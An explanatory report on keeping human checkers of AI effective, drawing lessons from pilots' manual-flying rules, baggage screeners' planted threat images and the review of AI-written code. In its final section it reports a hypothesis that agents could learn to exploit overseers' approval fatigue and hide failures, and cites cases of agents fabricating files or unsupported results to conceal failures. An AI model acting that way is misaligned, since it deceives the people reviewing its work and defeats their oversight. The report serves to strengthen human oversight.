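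These results matter for human checkers because most checkers do only mental work. An office worker who checks an AI's output has to keep track of the case, notice when a figure does not fit and find out why. In the physicians' heart-sounds experiment, few people reported that the AI had got worse. The pilots, by contrast, remarked on the fault in 47 of 48 instances, but often did not investigate it further. All five who failed to compare the faulty altimeter with the working ones strayed from their assigned altitude. If an organisation trains checkers only to be suspicious, they may therefore notice a problem and still let the error through.

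Casner and colleagues think pilots may keep these mental skills if they closely follow what the automation is doing. About every two minutes, they asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time with the autopilot on, and 6.9 percent when flying by hand from the basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56, which accounts for about 30 percent of the variation). They also had more stall warnings when the airspeed readings were false (a correlation of 0.76). These correlations do not establish the cause, since people who concentrate poorly might do badly in the simulator even if they had never used an autopilot.

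A larger weakness is that the study has no scores from before the pilots began to rely on automation, so the researchers could not measure a decline. Forgetting is still a likely explanation, because all 16 pilots said they had trained thoroughly in the older navigation method and none still practised it. A 1971 experiment supports this interpretation. Researchers trained pilots, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. Their hand-eye skills had lasted well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

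Other evidence is less reassuring about how well pilots fly by hand. *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General, cites a Flight Safety Foundation study of 30 experienced airline pilots. They needed 4 points out of 5 to meet the official standard for manoeuvres on basic instruments. Their average scores ranged from 3.2 for take-offs down to 2.4 for holding patterns, even though 80 percent said they usually flew by hand below 10,000 feet. Organisations should therefore not rely on checkers' own opinions of how well they would do without the machine.

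### What the rules require and what regulators advise

In January 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert, *Manual Flight Operations*, which reported a rise in manual handling errors. The FAA encouraged airlines to give pilots opportunities to fly by hand when the workload was low, but did not yet require them to.

The binding rule came in November 2013, partly in response to a 2009 crash near Buffalo, according to PBS. It requires airlines to train pilots in a simulator to fly by hand at low speed and during arrivals and departures, and to recover from stalls, upsets and bounced landings. Pilots must also practise handling the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the fault that began the Air France accident. Airlines had until 2019 to comply.

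The FAA repeated its advice in a second alert in 2017, described in *Maintaining Manual Skills* (Werfelman, 2017), and expanded on it in Advisory Circular 120-123, *Flightpath Management* (FAA, 2022). It lists the manoeuvres that the law requires but adds no legal obligations. In the circular, the FAA recommends that pilots periodically fly a whole departure and arrival by hand, and potentially a whole flight. The captain should decide when this is safe, taking account of weather, traffic, fatigue and the crew's experience. The FAA still listed the circular as active in October 2025.

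The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is more cautious. Its bulletin *Manual Flight Training and Operations*, revised in June 2025, encourages manual flying in training and, "when feasible", on ordinary flights. EASA notes that the FAA's circular allows for extensive manual flying, and asks airlines to assess the conditions carefully before they permit it on commercial flights. It also asks them to use flight data to check whether manual flying leads to larger deviations. The bulletin is advice too, and European airlines' policies range from using full automation except during take-off and landing to switching it off whenever possible below a certain altitude.

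The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN aviation agency, publishes recommendations on manual handling in its manual on preventing and recovering from aircraft upsets, according to an FAA handout. The United States also presented a draft of its circular to ICAO's assembly in the paper *Update on U.S. Flight Path Management Advisory Circular*, but the paper did not make the American advice an international rule.

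| Document | What airlines should do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| FAA safety alert, January 2013 | Give pilots chances to fly by hand | Advice |
| FAA training rule, November 2013 | Train pilots on specified manual manoeuvres in a simulator | Mandatory |
| FAA circular 120-123, November 2022 | Encourage manual flying on ordinary flights, test it with unexpected events | Advice |
| EASA bulletin, revised June 2025 | Include manual flying in training and, with care, on ordinary flights | Advice |

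In the United States, the FAA restricts autopilot use during take-off and the first part of the climb, but the extended manual flying that would exercise a pilot's skills on an ordinary flight is only recommended. The requirement added by the 2013 rule applies to simulator training. People who recommend the pilot's model for office work sometimes overstate what pilots are required to do. For example, *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article from July 2026, says that pilots "must regularly fly without autopilot" and proposes similar practice for people who work with AI.

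The article is right that institutions should be responsible for practice, rather than relying on individuals' good intentions. An airline has to provide the simulator and instructors, so pilots do not need to ask for practice or fit it in around other work. In Gan and Gan's model, better tools gave an organisation less reason to pay for human skill. A legal duty to provide practice makes the employer pay for it even when that incentive weakens.

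### The skill that airlines hardly tested

The inspector general's 2016 audit found that the FAA had done less about monitoring, which means watching the aircraft's path, its automation and the other pilot's actions. This is the part of a pilot's job closest to a human checker's. The auditors obtained 19 simulator training plans from nine randomly chosen airlines, and only five of the plans specifically mentioned monitoring. FAA inspectors said they did not know how to assess monitoring beyond listening for the remarks pilots make when they take an action or notice a change.

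The 2013 rule did not fill this gap. It requires airlines to include monitoring in their procedures and in some simulator sessions, but not to grade pilots on it. The auditors considered this a mistake, partly because experts believed that pilots concentrate on what they know will be tested. They mentioned better tests, such as checking whether a pilot notices a changed autopilot setting or a departure from the planned path.

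The DOT Office of Inspector General recommended that the FAA define ways to measure how well pilots monitor. The FAA agreed to describe pilots' monitoring duties but declined to base training on such measures, so the auditors left the recommendation open. The 2022 circular has a chapter on monitoring and how to train pilots in it, but that chapter is also advisory.

Manual flying had a similar problem. FAA officials estimated that pilots used automation 90 percent of the time, but had no industry-wide data to confirm it. Only two of the nine airlines had analysed how much their pilots used the autopilot, and two discouraged manual flying under normal conditions. One of those two allowed it mainly in "low-threat" environments, but its managers said its pilots rarely or never flew in them. A pilot who conducted official tests told the auditors that most candidates switched on the autopilot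 as soon as they could, to avoid making a mistake while being graded.

The audit took place before the new training became compulsory, so it cannot show whether the rule worked. The FAA also had not checked whether its 2013 advice had led to more manual flying. Aviation is therefore a good example of how to make practice an employer's duty, but it provides much less evidence about how much practice is enough.

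### What practice would cost in an office

An office can estimate how much time practice without AI would add. If a case takes three times as long without AI as with it, and the office sets aside one case in 20 for practice, total time rises by 10 percent, because each practice case adds twice the time of a case done with AI (0.05 × 2). Setting aside one case in five raises the total by 40 percent. If cases take only twice as long without AI, both increases are half as large.

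If the AI is usually better than the person, the worse decisions people make without it could do more harm than the extra time they take. The company can avoid most of that harm by running the AI after the checker has answered, then having a second person settle any disagreement before the decision takes effect. Practice on real cases is unsuitable when the work is urgent or a mistake would do harm before anyone could correct it.

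Closed cases from the archive are safer and serve much the same purpose as a flight simulator. They can also include serious errors that rarely occur in daily work. Casner and colleagues cite evidence that simulation on an ordinary computer may be enough to maintain mental skills, so an office would not need equipment as expensive as an airline's. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, notes that military organisations have long faced a similar problem, since they have to keep people ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

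Practice works best as a test when someone knows the right answer. In a simulator, the instructor knows which instrument is broken because they set the fault. Office tasks with fixed rules, such as calculating tax or checking whether a contract was in force on a certain date, also have answers that a second person can verify. For other tasks, people learn the answer only later. A bank eventually learns whether many of its borrowers repaid their loans, but it does not learn whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

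Some tasks have no single right answer. The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who, after two years of reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, may lose the feel for a strategic omission. A law firm could have two senior lawyers agree in advance on the points a good draft must contain, and grade the exercise against that list. It should not use the AI's draft as the answer key, because lawyers would get higher marks for repeating the AI's mistakes.

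The practice also has to include surprises. In Casner and colleagues' study, pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings did no better with the three faults than pilots who said they did not. The researchers suggest that airline training may cover only a few familiar failures. The FAA also warns that pilots know many of the required manual exercises so well that the exercises may not measure their real skill. An office that used the same ten training files every year would have the same problem, so it should change the errors and include some files with nothing wrong.

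Nobody has established how often office workers need to practise without AI. The FAA advises airlines against fixed quotas, such as ten hours of manual flying a month, unless they have scientific evidence for them. A company could start by having staff handle a small share of cases without AI, and increase that share if their unaided results get worse. Existing flying rules suggest that mental skills need more frequent use than physical ones. Casner and colleagues note that pilots who haven't flown for almost two years may still fly in good visibility without passengers, but the limit for flying on instruments is six months.

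### Correcting an error today or improving a checker for tomorrow

A company with little time for checking may have to choose between giving a case to the person most likely to correct an error and giving it to someone who would learn more from it. *Adaptive Complementarity in Human–AI Systems* (Heydari, 2026) models this choice. In the model, each case has several parts and succeeds only if all of them are right. An AI does every part, and a different specialist can review each one. A review may correct an error, improve the specialist's skills and give the AI feedback to learn from.

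Suppose a company approves new suppliers, and each approval needs correct technical, budget and compliance assessments. Four cases arrive in each period, but there is time to review only one assessment in one case. Heydari starts with an AI that gets each assessment right 60 percent of the time and a specialist who corrects a wrong assessment 40 percent of the time when reviewing it.

Without a review, all three assessments are right in 21.6 percent of cases (0.6³), which gives 0.864 successful cases per period. The review finds and corrects an error 16 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4). The correction produces a successful case only if the other two assessments are right, so the review adds 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 0.058 cases. Heydari values the specialist's time at about 0.083 cases, which is more than the review adds, so the review isn't worthwhile if judged by today's results alone.

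The review becomes worthwhile because the specialist and the AI learn from it. The specialist has a 25 percent chance of moving up a level, which raises the share of errors they can correct from 40 to 65 percent. After each successful correction, the AI has an 80 percent chance of improving from 60 to 75 percent accuracy on that assessment. One review therefore has a 12.8 percent chance (0.16 × 0.8) of improving the AI, which would add 0.216 successful cases in every later period. That averages about 0.028 cases per period, so one more period is roughly enough to make the review worthwhile, even before counting the specialist's own progress.

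Now suppose the technical specialist has reached the highest level and corrects 90 percent of errors, while the technical AI has improved to 75 percent accuracy. The other two specialists and their AIs are still at the starting level. A technical review would add 0.081 successful cases today and a compliance review 0.072, so a manager who wanted the most corrections today would choose the technical review. With 20 periods left, however, the best policy in the model is to review compliance or the budget. The likely reason is that the other two specialists can still improve with practice, while the technical specialist has nothing more to learn. AI learning is a less likely explanation, because the technical review has the slightly larger expected benefit from it in the next period.

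Over 30 periods, the best policy produces 29.15 successful cases after costs, with later periods counting for less. The best schedule fixed in advance produces 26.62, and choosing the assessment at random produces 26.30. Heydari found that a simple rule does almost exactly as well as the best policy. Under this rule, the company reviews the assessment on which the AI is least accurate, chooses the more capable specialist if there is a tie, and stops when the AI can no longer improve.

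The specialists in Heydari's model never forget, so it leaves out the skill loss that worries airlines. They also improve by reviewing the AI's work, so the model does not test practice without AI. Heydari chose the numbers for illustration, and most of the advantage over a fixed schedule depends on the AI learning from corrections. Without that learning, the advantage fell from 2.53 successful cases to less than 0.001.

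A fixed practice schedule may be a better starting point for the many companies whose AI systems do not learn from corrections and whose employees forget skills without practice. These companies can send most cases to the people who are best at correcting the AI, as long as every checker also handles a case without it by a set date, or sooner after a poor result.

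## Airport baggage screening: planted test images

Airport security officers, called screeners, search X-ray images of passengers' bags for guns, knives and bombs, which hardly any bags contain. At many airports, software adds a picture of a weapon to some of the images and records whether the screener finds it. Unlike pilots in a simulator, screeners take these tests during ordinary work, without knowing which bag is the test. A company that seeds errors into an AI's work is using the same method.

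### Why people miss what they rarely see

People miss far more targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with volunteers who looked for a tool among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. When half of the images contained a target, the volunteers missed 7 percent of the targets. When only one image in a hundred did, they missed 30 percent, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

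Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *Even Expert Mammographers Can Miss Breast Cancer Cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed 30 percent of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12 percent. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the second reading also took place outside their normal work.

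The prevalence effect seems to apply separately to each kind of target. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players found 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

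When targets become rare, people may give up the search sooner or want more evidence before they report a target. In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift in how much evidence people wanted (*g* = −1.80). People's ability to tell targets from harmless objects did not change reliably (*g* = 0.13, confidence interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals were not significantly less affected than novices. The shift may be smaller than this average suggests, because small studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

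An invented example shows why people might make this shift. Suppose two screeners with the same *d′* of 2.5 each check 1,000 bags, 10 of which contain a weapon. The first reports anything faintly suspicious, and might miss 7 percent of the weapons and raise a false alarm on 15 percent of the harmless bags. That makes about 149 wrong decisions, nearly all of them false alarms. The second is more cautious about reporting, and might miss 30 percent of the weapons but raise a false alarm on only 2.4 percent of the harmless bags, which makes about 27 wrong decisions. The second screener makes far fewer errors but lets through three weapons instead of fewer than one, which is a worse result for an airport.

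Because of this effect, people who check an AI's work can catch a smaller share of its errors when the AI improves, even if they are as skilled as before.

The effect is hard to remove. Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and making them answer more slowly. Only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and these also increased false alarms, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. Newer experiments have had some success with other methods. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023), people found rare targets more quickly and accurately when targets carried unequal rewards, although prevalence still had the stronger influence. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* (2021), researchers taught novices to recognise 14 kinds of safe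 item so that they could search for whatever did not belong. Some researchers have reduced the effect by falsely telling people that they had missed targets, but an employer could hardly do this to its staff.

### How threat image projection works

Threat image projection (TIP) makes weapons appear more often on the screen by adding images of them to X-rays of real passengers' bags. The software selects an X-ray of a weapon from a library and chooses a position and angle for it inside the bag. It then merges the two images, adjusting the weapon's colour and brightness to suit its material and any overlapping objects.

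The screener sees the combined image and decides as usual whether the bag needs a further search. If the screener reports the weapon, a message immediately reveals that it was a test. The software stores each result, and the results are used to work out each screener's hit rate, the share of planted weapons he or she found.

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection (TIP). *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that at many airports under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a separate image test before they return to work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that screeners in the United States must also retrain if their monthly result is below the standard.

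### Whether planted weapons help screeners find real ones

Becker's team tested the idea on students, who looked for a letter T among Ls. One display in ten contained a T. For part of the experiment, the researchers added 50 displays. For some students, all of these contained a T, and for others, half did. After the student answered, the researchers circled any T in red. The students then found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with no significant increase in false alarms.

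The benefit was narrow, however. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. When all the planted letters were of one kind, the students got no better at finding the other. In a later experiment, four-fifths of the planted letters were of one kind. Detection of that letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent, while detection of the other rose from 66.9 to 69.9 percent, which could be chance. Eye tracking suggested that this was because the students' eyes went first to shapes that resembled the letter the researchers planted most often. The students did not look at more items before giving up.

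Planting targets helped even when the students got no feedback, so Becker and colleagues think it works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, partly because people who miss a planted target would otherwise never know it was there. But feedback on every image may be harmful. Caruso and colleagues found a larger prevalence effect in studies where people were told after each image whether they had been right, presumably because nearly every message confirmed that there was nothing to find. An airport that gives feedback only on planted weapons avoids this problem.

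The evidence from airports is weaker. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted TIP compared with those that did not, and screeners said TIP made the work more engaging. But the airports may have differed in other ways, and nobody can count the real weapons that screeners miss. The United States keeps its TIP results secret, so outside researchers struggle to find out which settings work best.

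In a 2016 study of simulated screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, however, planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. An organisation that can afford a second checker may therefore catch few extra errors by planting test cases, though it could still use them to measure how often its checkers miss errors.

If AI software marked suspicious bags, weapons would become more common among the marked bags and rarer among the others, just as cancers became rarer in the low-scoring mammograms of the Swedish MASAI trial. The airport would need to plant images of weapons in unmarked bags too, because only the screener can catch the weapons that the software misses.

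### Test images that look artificial

Planted images are useful only if they look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners at a European airport to rate 600 such images, and the screeners judged 34 percent unrealistic. Some had visible flaws, such as a weapon that seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. Others showed something no attacker would do, such as placing a gun on top of a small purse.

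Screeners found 65 percent of the images unrealistic when the weapon was in a tray of loose items, such as jackets and laptops, compared with 8 percent when it was inside a bag. The researchers recommend putting more of the planted weapons in bags but keeping some in trays, because screeners might otherwise stop looking carefully at trays.

Screeners at this airport found 88 percent of planted weapons on average. They probably find fewer real ones, because unrealistic images are generally easier to spot. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of editing instead of weapons. The results are still useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on planted images also tend to do better on a certification test.

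TIP also makes screeners think weapons are more common than they are. This is partly intended, since it makes them readier to report one, but it may also lead to more unnecessary bag searches. The hit rate therefore measures detection by screeners who expect tests. If the airport stopped planting images, detection would probably fall, and the airport would no longer be measuring it.

### Choosing errors to plant in an AI's work

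Suppose a team reviews 1,000 AI-written reports a month, and two of them contain a serious error. If the company plants errors in 20 others, the share of faulty reports rises from 0.2 to 2.2 percent. The reviewers now have a reason to expect errors, and the company can see how many of the planted ones they catch.

The company should plant every kind of error that worries it, such as a wrong figure, a citation of a court case that does not exist, or code that skips a permission check. The experiments with letters suggest that reviewers who see only wrong figures may not get better at noticing false citations. Reading a report is very different from finding a letter on a screen, so the result may not carry over, but planting every kind of error is a reasonable precaution.

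The AI's past mistakes are the best source of realistic errors to plant, and the company can collect them from corrections, complaints and audits. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends also planting errors from other sources and comparing how often reviewers miss each kind. If they miss 50 percent of the AI's errors but only 20 percent of the others, the ratio of the two miss rates is 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean that the AI's errors are no harder for them to catch than the others. A high ratio could mean that the AI's mistakes are especially plausible, or that reviewers have adopted its assumptions. The paper proposes calculating the ratio separately for each type of error, because a reviewer can be better at catching some types than others.

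The test also needs error-free items of the same kind, so that the company can count false alarms. Before using a planted error, the company could ask experienced staff who will not take the test whether the error looks artificial. It should also remove accidental clues, such as an unusual file date. It should put some errors in long, complicated reports and some in simple ones, for the same reason that airports keep planting weapons in trays. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* also recommends keeping the test set confidential and changing it regularly.

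### Removing the errors that reviewers miss

A screener who misses a planted gun lets no weapon through, because the gun is only in the image. If a reviewer misses an error planted in a live report, however, a customer may act on it. The safest method is to plant errors only in copies of closed cases and mix these into the queue. Some airport systems similarly show a complete, pre-recorded image of a bag with a weapon in it. This works only where screeners can't see the bag itself, and an office would likewise have to choose cases that reviewers won't recognise.

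If the company has to use live cases, it should keep the correct version and a list of the planted errors outside the reviewers' system. When a reviewer approves an item with a planted error, the release step should hold it, show the reviewer the error and restore the correct version. Somebody should then check everything released that day against the list. Urgent cases are unsuitable because even a short hold could do harm. Planted code should never be able to reach the version customers use, and planted errors must stay out of any data the company uses to train its AI.

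### What else to record

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes several indicators to go with the catch rate on planted errors. They include the same reviewers' catch rate without the AI, the median review time compared with the time available, and how often reviewers disagree with the AI when they judge a case before seeing its answer.

The most useful of the other indicators may be the override rate compared with the AI's measured error rate, which sets an upper limit on the catch rate without the need to plant errors. If an audit shows that the AI is wrong in 2 percent of cases, and a reviewer overrules it in 0.5 percent, the reviewer is catching at most a quarter of its errors, even if every override is correct. According to the paper, a reviewer who never overrules an AI that is known to make errors is not reviewing at all. The paper proposes these indicators but gives no data on how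 well they work.

### One reviewer's score and a team's score

A reviewer who finds 24 of 30 planted errors has scored 80 percent, but luck plays a large part in such a small test. The exact 95 percent confidence interval for the true catch rate runs from about 61 to 92 percent, so the reviewer could be missing as many as two errors in five or as few as one in thirteen. Someone with a true rate of 61 percent would have a 2.5 percent chance of finding 24 or more, and someone with a true rate of 92 percent would have the same chance of finding 24 or fewer.

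| Planted errors found | Catch rate | 95 percent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 13 of 30 | 43% | 25% to 63% |
| 24 of 30 | 80% | 61% to 92% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% | 88% to 100% |
| 240 of 300 | 80% | 75% to 84% |

A monthly pass mark makes this worse. Suppose the company requires reviewers to find at least 21 of 30 planted errors each month. A reviewer whose true catch rate is a steady 80 percent has a 6 percent chance of failing in any one month, and a 53 percent chance of failing at least once in a year. In a team of ten such reviewers, at least one will fail in almost half of all months. But a reviewer with a true catch rate of 60 percent will still pass 18 percent of the time.

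A manager may also learn little about a person from their misses. In *Errors in visual search* (2024), people's misses were almost entirely random when the targets were clearly visible, so someone who missed a target once might well have found it on another look. People missed faint targets more consistently, and a simple change to the task reduced some of those errors. So if several reviewers keep missing the same type of planted error, the company should look at their training or how the software presents the information.

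A team's result is much more precise. If ten reviewers each receive 30 planted errors and together find 240 of the 300, the interval narrows to between 75 and 84 percent. This assumes the reviewers receive different errors. If all ten receive the same 30, the result depends heavily on how difficult those 30 are, and the interval is too narrow.

An average can hide one weak reviewer, since nine people who catch 84 percent and one who catches 44 percent also average 80 percent. But a score that low stands out even in a small test. For someone who finds 13 of 30, the upper end of the interval is 63 percent, so bad luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

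The company needs about 250 planted errors to measure one person's catch rate to within about 5 percentage points. At four a week per person, one checker takes more than a year to see that many, while a team of ten takes a little over six weeks. Most companies can therefore track a team from month to month, but can judge individuals only over a long period or when their results are extreme.

If scores affect pay, reviewers have a reason to warn one another about planted errors or to reject anything doubtful. The company should tell staff before it starts planting errors, give each reviewer immediate feedback in private, and normally report only the team's results to managers. If a reviewer scores very low, the company should give them a longer test and check whether they had enough time and information. If the longer test confirms the problem, retraining and retesting the reviewer, as airports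 do, is better than a penalty.

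## Software teams: reviewing code that AI writes faster than people can read

Programmers checked one another's code long before AI wrote any. A programmer who wants to change a shared program submits a pull request, which shows the lines to add or remove. Automated tests run on it, and a colleague usually reads it, asks questions, and approves it or requests corrections. Someone then merges the change, adding it to the main version of the program. If it causes trouble later, the team can revert it, which restores the old code.

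Before AI, two people normally understood each change, because the author had worked out every line and the reviewer had read it. When an AI agent writes the code, the person submitting it may only have read it, perhaps quickly, so the reviewer may be the first person to study it closely.

In June 2026, Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that its model Claude had written over 80 percent of the code the company merged in May. Google has said that AI writes 75 percent of its new code. Both companies sell AI coding tools and reported these figures themselves, and the figures do not show how carefully anyone read the code.

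### A company that set out to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within twelve months. The company did not cap spending on AI tools, and its spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026.

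The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time the company labelled about 90 percent of pull requests as written by AI. The main estimate from He and colleagues is that AI raised a developer's output by about half, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Two other statistical methods gave average effects of 14 and 18 percent, neither statistically significant.

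The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times. The median pull request also grew, from 35 to 61 changed lines. Going by the study's averages, each reviewer faced about 2.4 times as many changed lines as before.

The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The table shows these percentages as numbers of pull requests, starting from 100 in early 2025.

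| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People therefore did more reviewing in total, but nine times as many changes went through without any human review. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a simple change carefully and approve it without comment. The study by He and colleagues measured how long pull requests waited for a decision, which does not show how long anyone spent reading them.

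Software took over much of the checking. The share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 percent, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically. This reduced the overall wait, but careful human review did not get faster. Before the rush, the slowest tenth of changes that received a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

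AI-written changes also seem to need slightly more attention. After adjustment for size, they received about 9 percent more human comments and took about 20 percent longer from first review to merge than the same developer's other pull requests in the same month. They did not go through more rounds of revision, although *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-written code.

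Evidence from open-source projects is mixed on whether AI-assisted code gets less human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this rate hardly changed from early 2024. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people account for much of the gap. Among contributors whom the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 percent to below 30 percent.

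*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that a person and an AI wrote together closed without an explicit review. Among these, requests from people with little ownership of the code went through faster, and with less scrutiny, than those from the project's core members. When people worked without AI, outsiders waited longer than core members. The reversal is worrying because an outsider using AI probably needs more checking, since neither the person nor the AI may know the project well.

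### What merge and revert rates leave out

At the company with the doubling target, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only slightly, from 91 to 85 percent, and the share that undid an earlier change also fell slightly. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they warn that they cannot rule out some loss of quality.

The merge rate is a poor test of review because it depends on the reviewers' own decisions. If they approved everything without looking, it would rise to 100 percent.

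Reverts provide better evidence, since they happen after the code has been in use. But a revert happens only if someone notices the fault, traces it to a particular change, and decides to undo that change instead of repairing it. Security holes that nobody has exploited and code that works but will be hard to maintain don't lead to reverts.

The revert rate can also stay steady while checking gets weaker, if the AI makes fewer errors than before. Because the rate is a share of all changes, it doesn't show growth in their number. If the same share of changes contains an undetected fault, 3.1 times as many changes bring 3.1 times as many such faults into the program.

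He and colleagues also checked whether more bug fixes followed AI-written changes. In the week after an AI-written change was merged, the developer who submitted it was 5.3 percentage points more likely than after other changes to submit a bug fix to the same part of the company's code. But the developer was also 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature there, so these developers were probably just busier. The researchers could not see whether the fix was to the same files, and they did not count fixes by other developers.

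At April 2026 levels of AI use, the number of bug-fix pull requests per developer was 2.6 times what it would have been before AI, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. Developers may have been clearing a backlog of old faults or, less reassuringly, repairing new ones that AI had introduced. The company's issue tracker might have shown which of these happened, but the researchers did not have it. The 2.6 figure may also be too high, because AI tools write more regular titles than people do, which makes their bug fixes easier to recognise.

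None of these measures shows what share of faults the human reviewers catch, since an AI reviewer, a test or a customer may have found the fault that led to a repair. A company could measure this by planting faults in pull requests, as airports plant images of weapons in X-ray scans. It could also have an experienced engineer re-examine a random sample of merged changes without seeing the earlier reviews.

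### Supervising work that one no longer does

The first check on an agent's code comes before the pull request, when the developer decides what to let the agent do and whether to accept the result. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about their use of Claude and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using it in 59 percent of their daily work on average, but more than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work. One estimated that reviewing and revising code had become at least 70 percent of the job.

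Some worried that relying on Claude was eroding the coding skills they needed to supervise it, a problem Anthropic calls the "paradox of supervision". A security engineer described one of Claude's solutions as "really smart in the dangerous way" and said that only an experienced person would have recognised the problem. Finding a difficult fault by hand also teaches a developer how the rest of the system works, and several people said they now learned less this way. Some occasionally solved a problem themselves even though they knew Claude could do it.

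Others were less concerned. One engineer admitted to losing skills but thought they would come back if needed. The accountants who had stopped calculating depreciation relearned it, but only after a client found errors in their reports.

Anthropic asked people for opinions and did not test their skills, so the survey does not show that anyone's declined. Respondents were not anonymous and were answering about their employer's own product, and people with strong views may have been more likely to respond. Claude has also become far more capable since August 2025.

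Claude Code asks for permission before each action by default, but users can let it continue without asking. In Anthropic's data, new users let it do so throughout about 20 percent of their sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. The figure was over 40 percent for people with at least 750 sessions, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), compared with 5 percent for newer users.

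Experienced users are moving from approving each action to monitoring the agent. They also interrupt it more often, which could mean that they have become better at noticing when it goes wrong. But some of the increase would occur even if they caught no more errors, because users who have switched off approval requests can no longer stop the agent by refusing permission and have to interrupt it instead. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) adds that part of the shift towards autonomy may reflect users adjusting the default settings to suit their preferences.

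The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, so most of this monitoring is not the long, uneventful watching that worried Bainbridge. Only the longest turns, roughly one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The number of short turns is probably the greater burden, since Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

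### Do agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell and colleagues argue that the design of AI agents makes these problems worse. A developer using an agent has to finish a task while making sure the agent does no harm. To judge a single step, the developer may need to know the agent's plan, its earlier actions, the tools it used and what could go wrong next. The agent produces this information faster than a person can read it, and its repeated permission requests cause approval fatigue.

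Mitchell and colleagues add that training could reinforce the problem. AI companies often use people's reactions to improve their systems, so a tired user's quick approval may count as a success. The agent could then learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that people approve without much thought. If it also learned which failures people tend to overlook, it might hide them. They cite research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results, but they do not document an agent that learned to exploit its users' fatigue, so this part remains a hypothesis.

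Some of their remedies are for developers of agents, who could set clear limits on what an agent may do without permission, so that it asks less often and about more important things. The agent could finish a related set of changes before asking for review, so that people can judge them together. Automated checks could cover whatever requires no judgement. Before an important approval, the agent could ask the user what assumption the approval rests on.

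Employers should also ensure that the person who approves the work does not benefit from its approval, and they should not reward reviewers for volume. They could watch for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or for reviewers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance and that people may change their behaviour to suit the measure. The company in He and colleagues' study had an obvious incentive problem. Its target counted merged pull requests, so a reviewer who held one up worked against the target.

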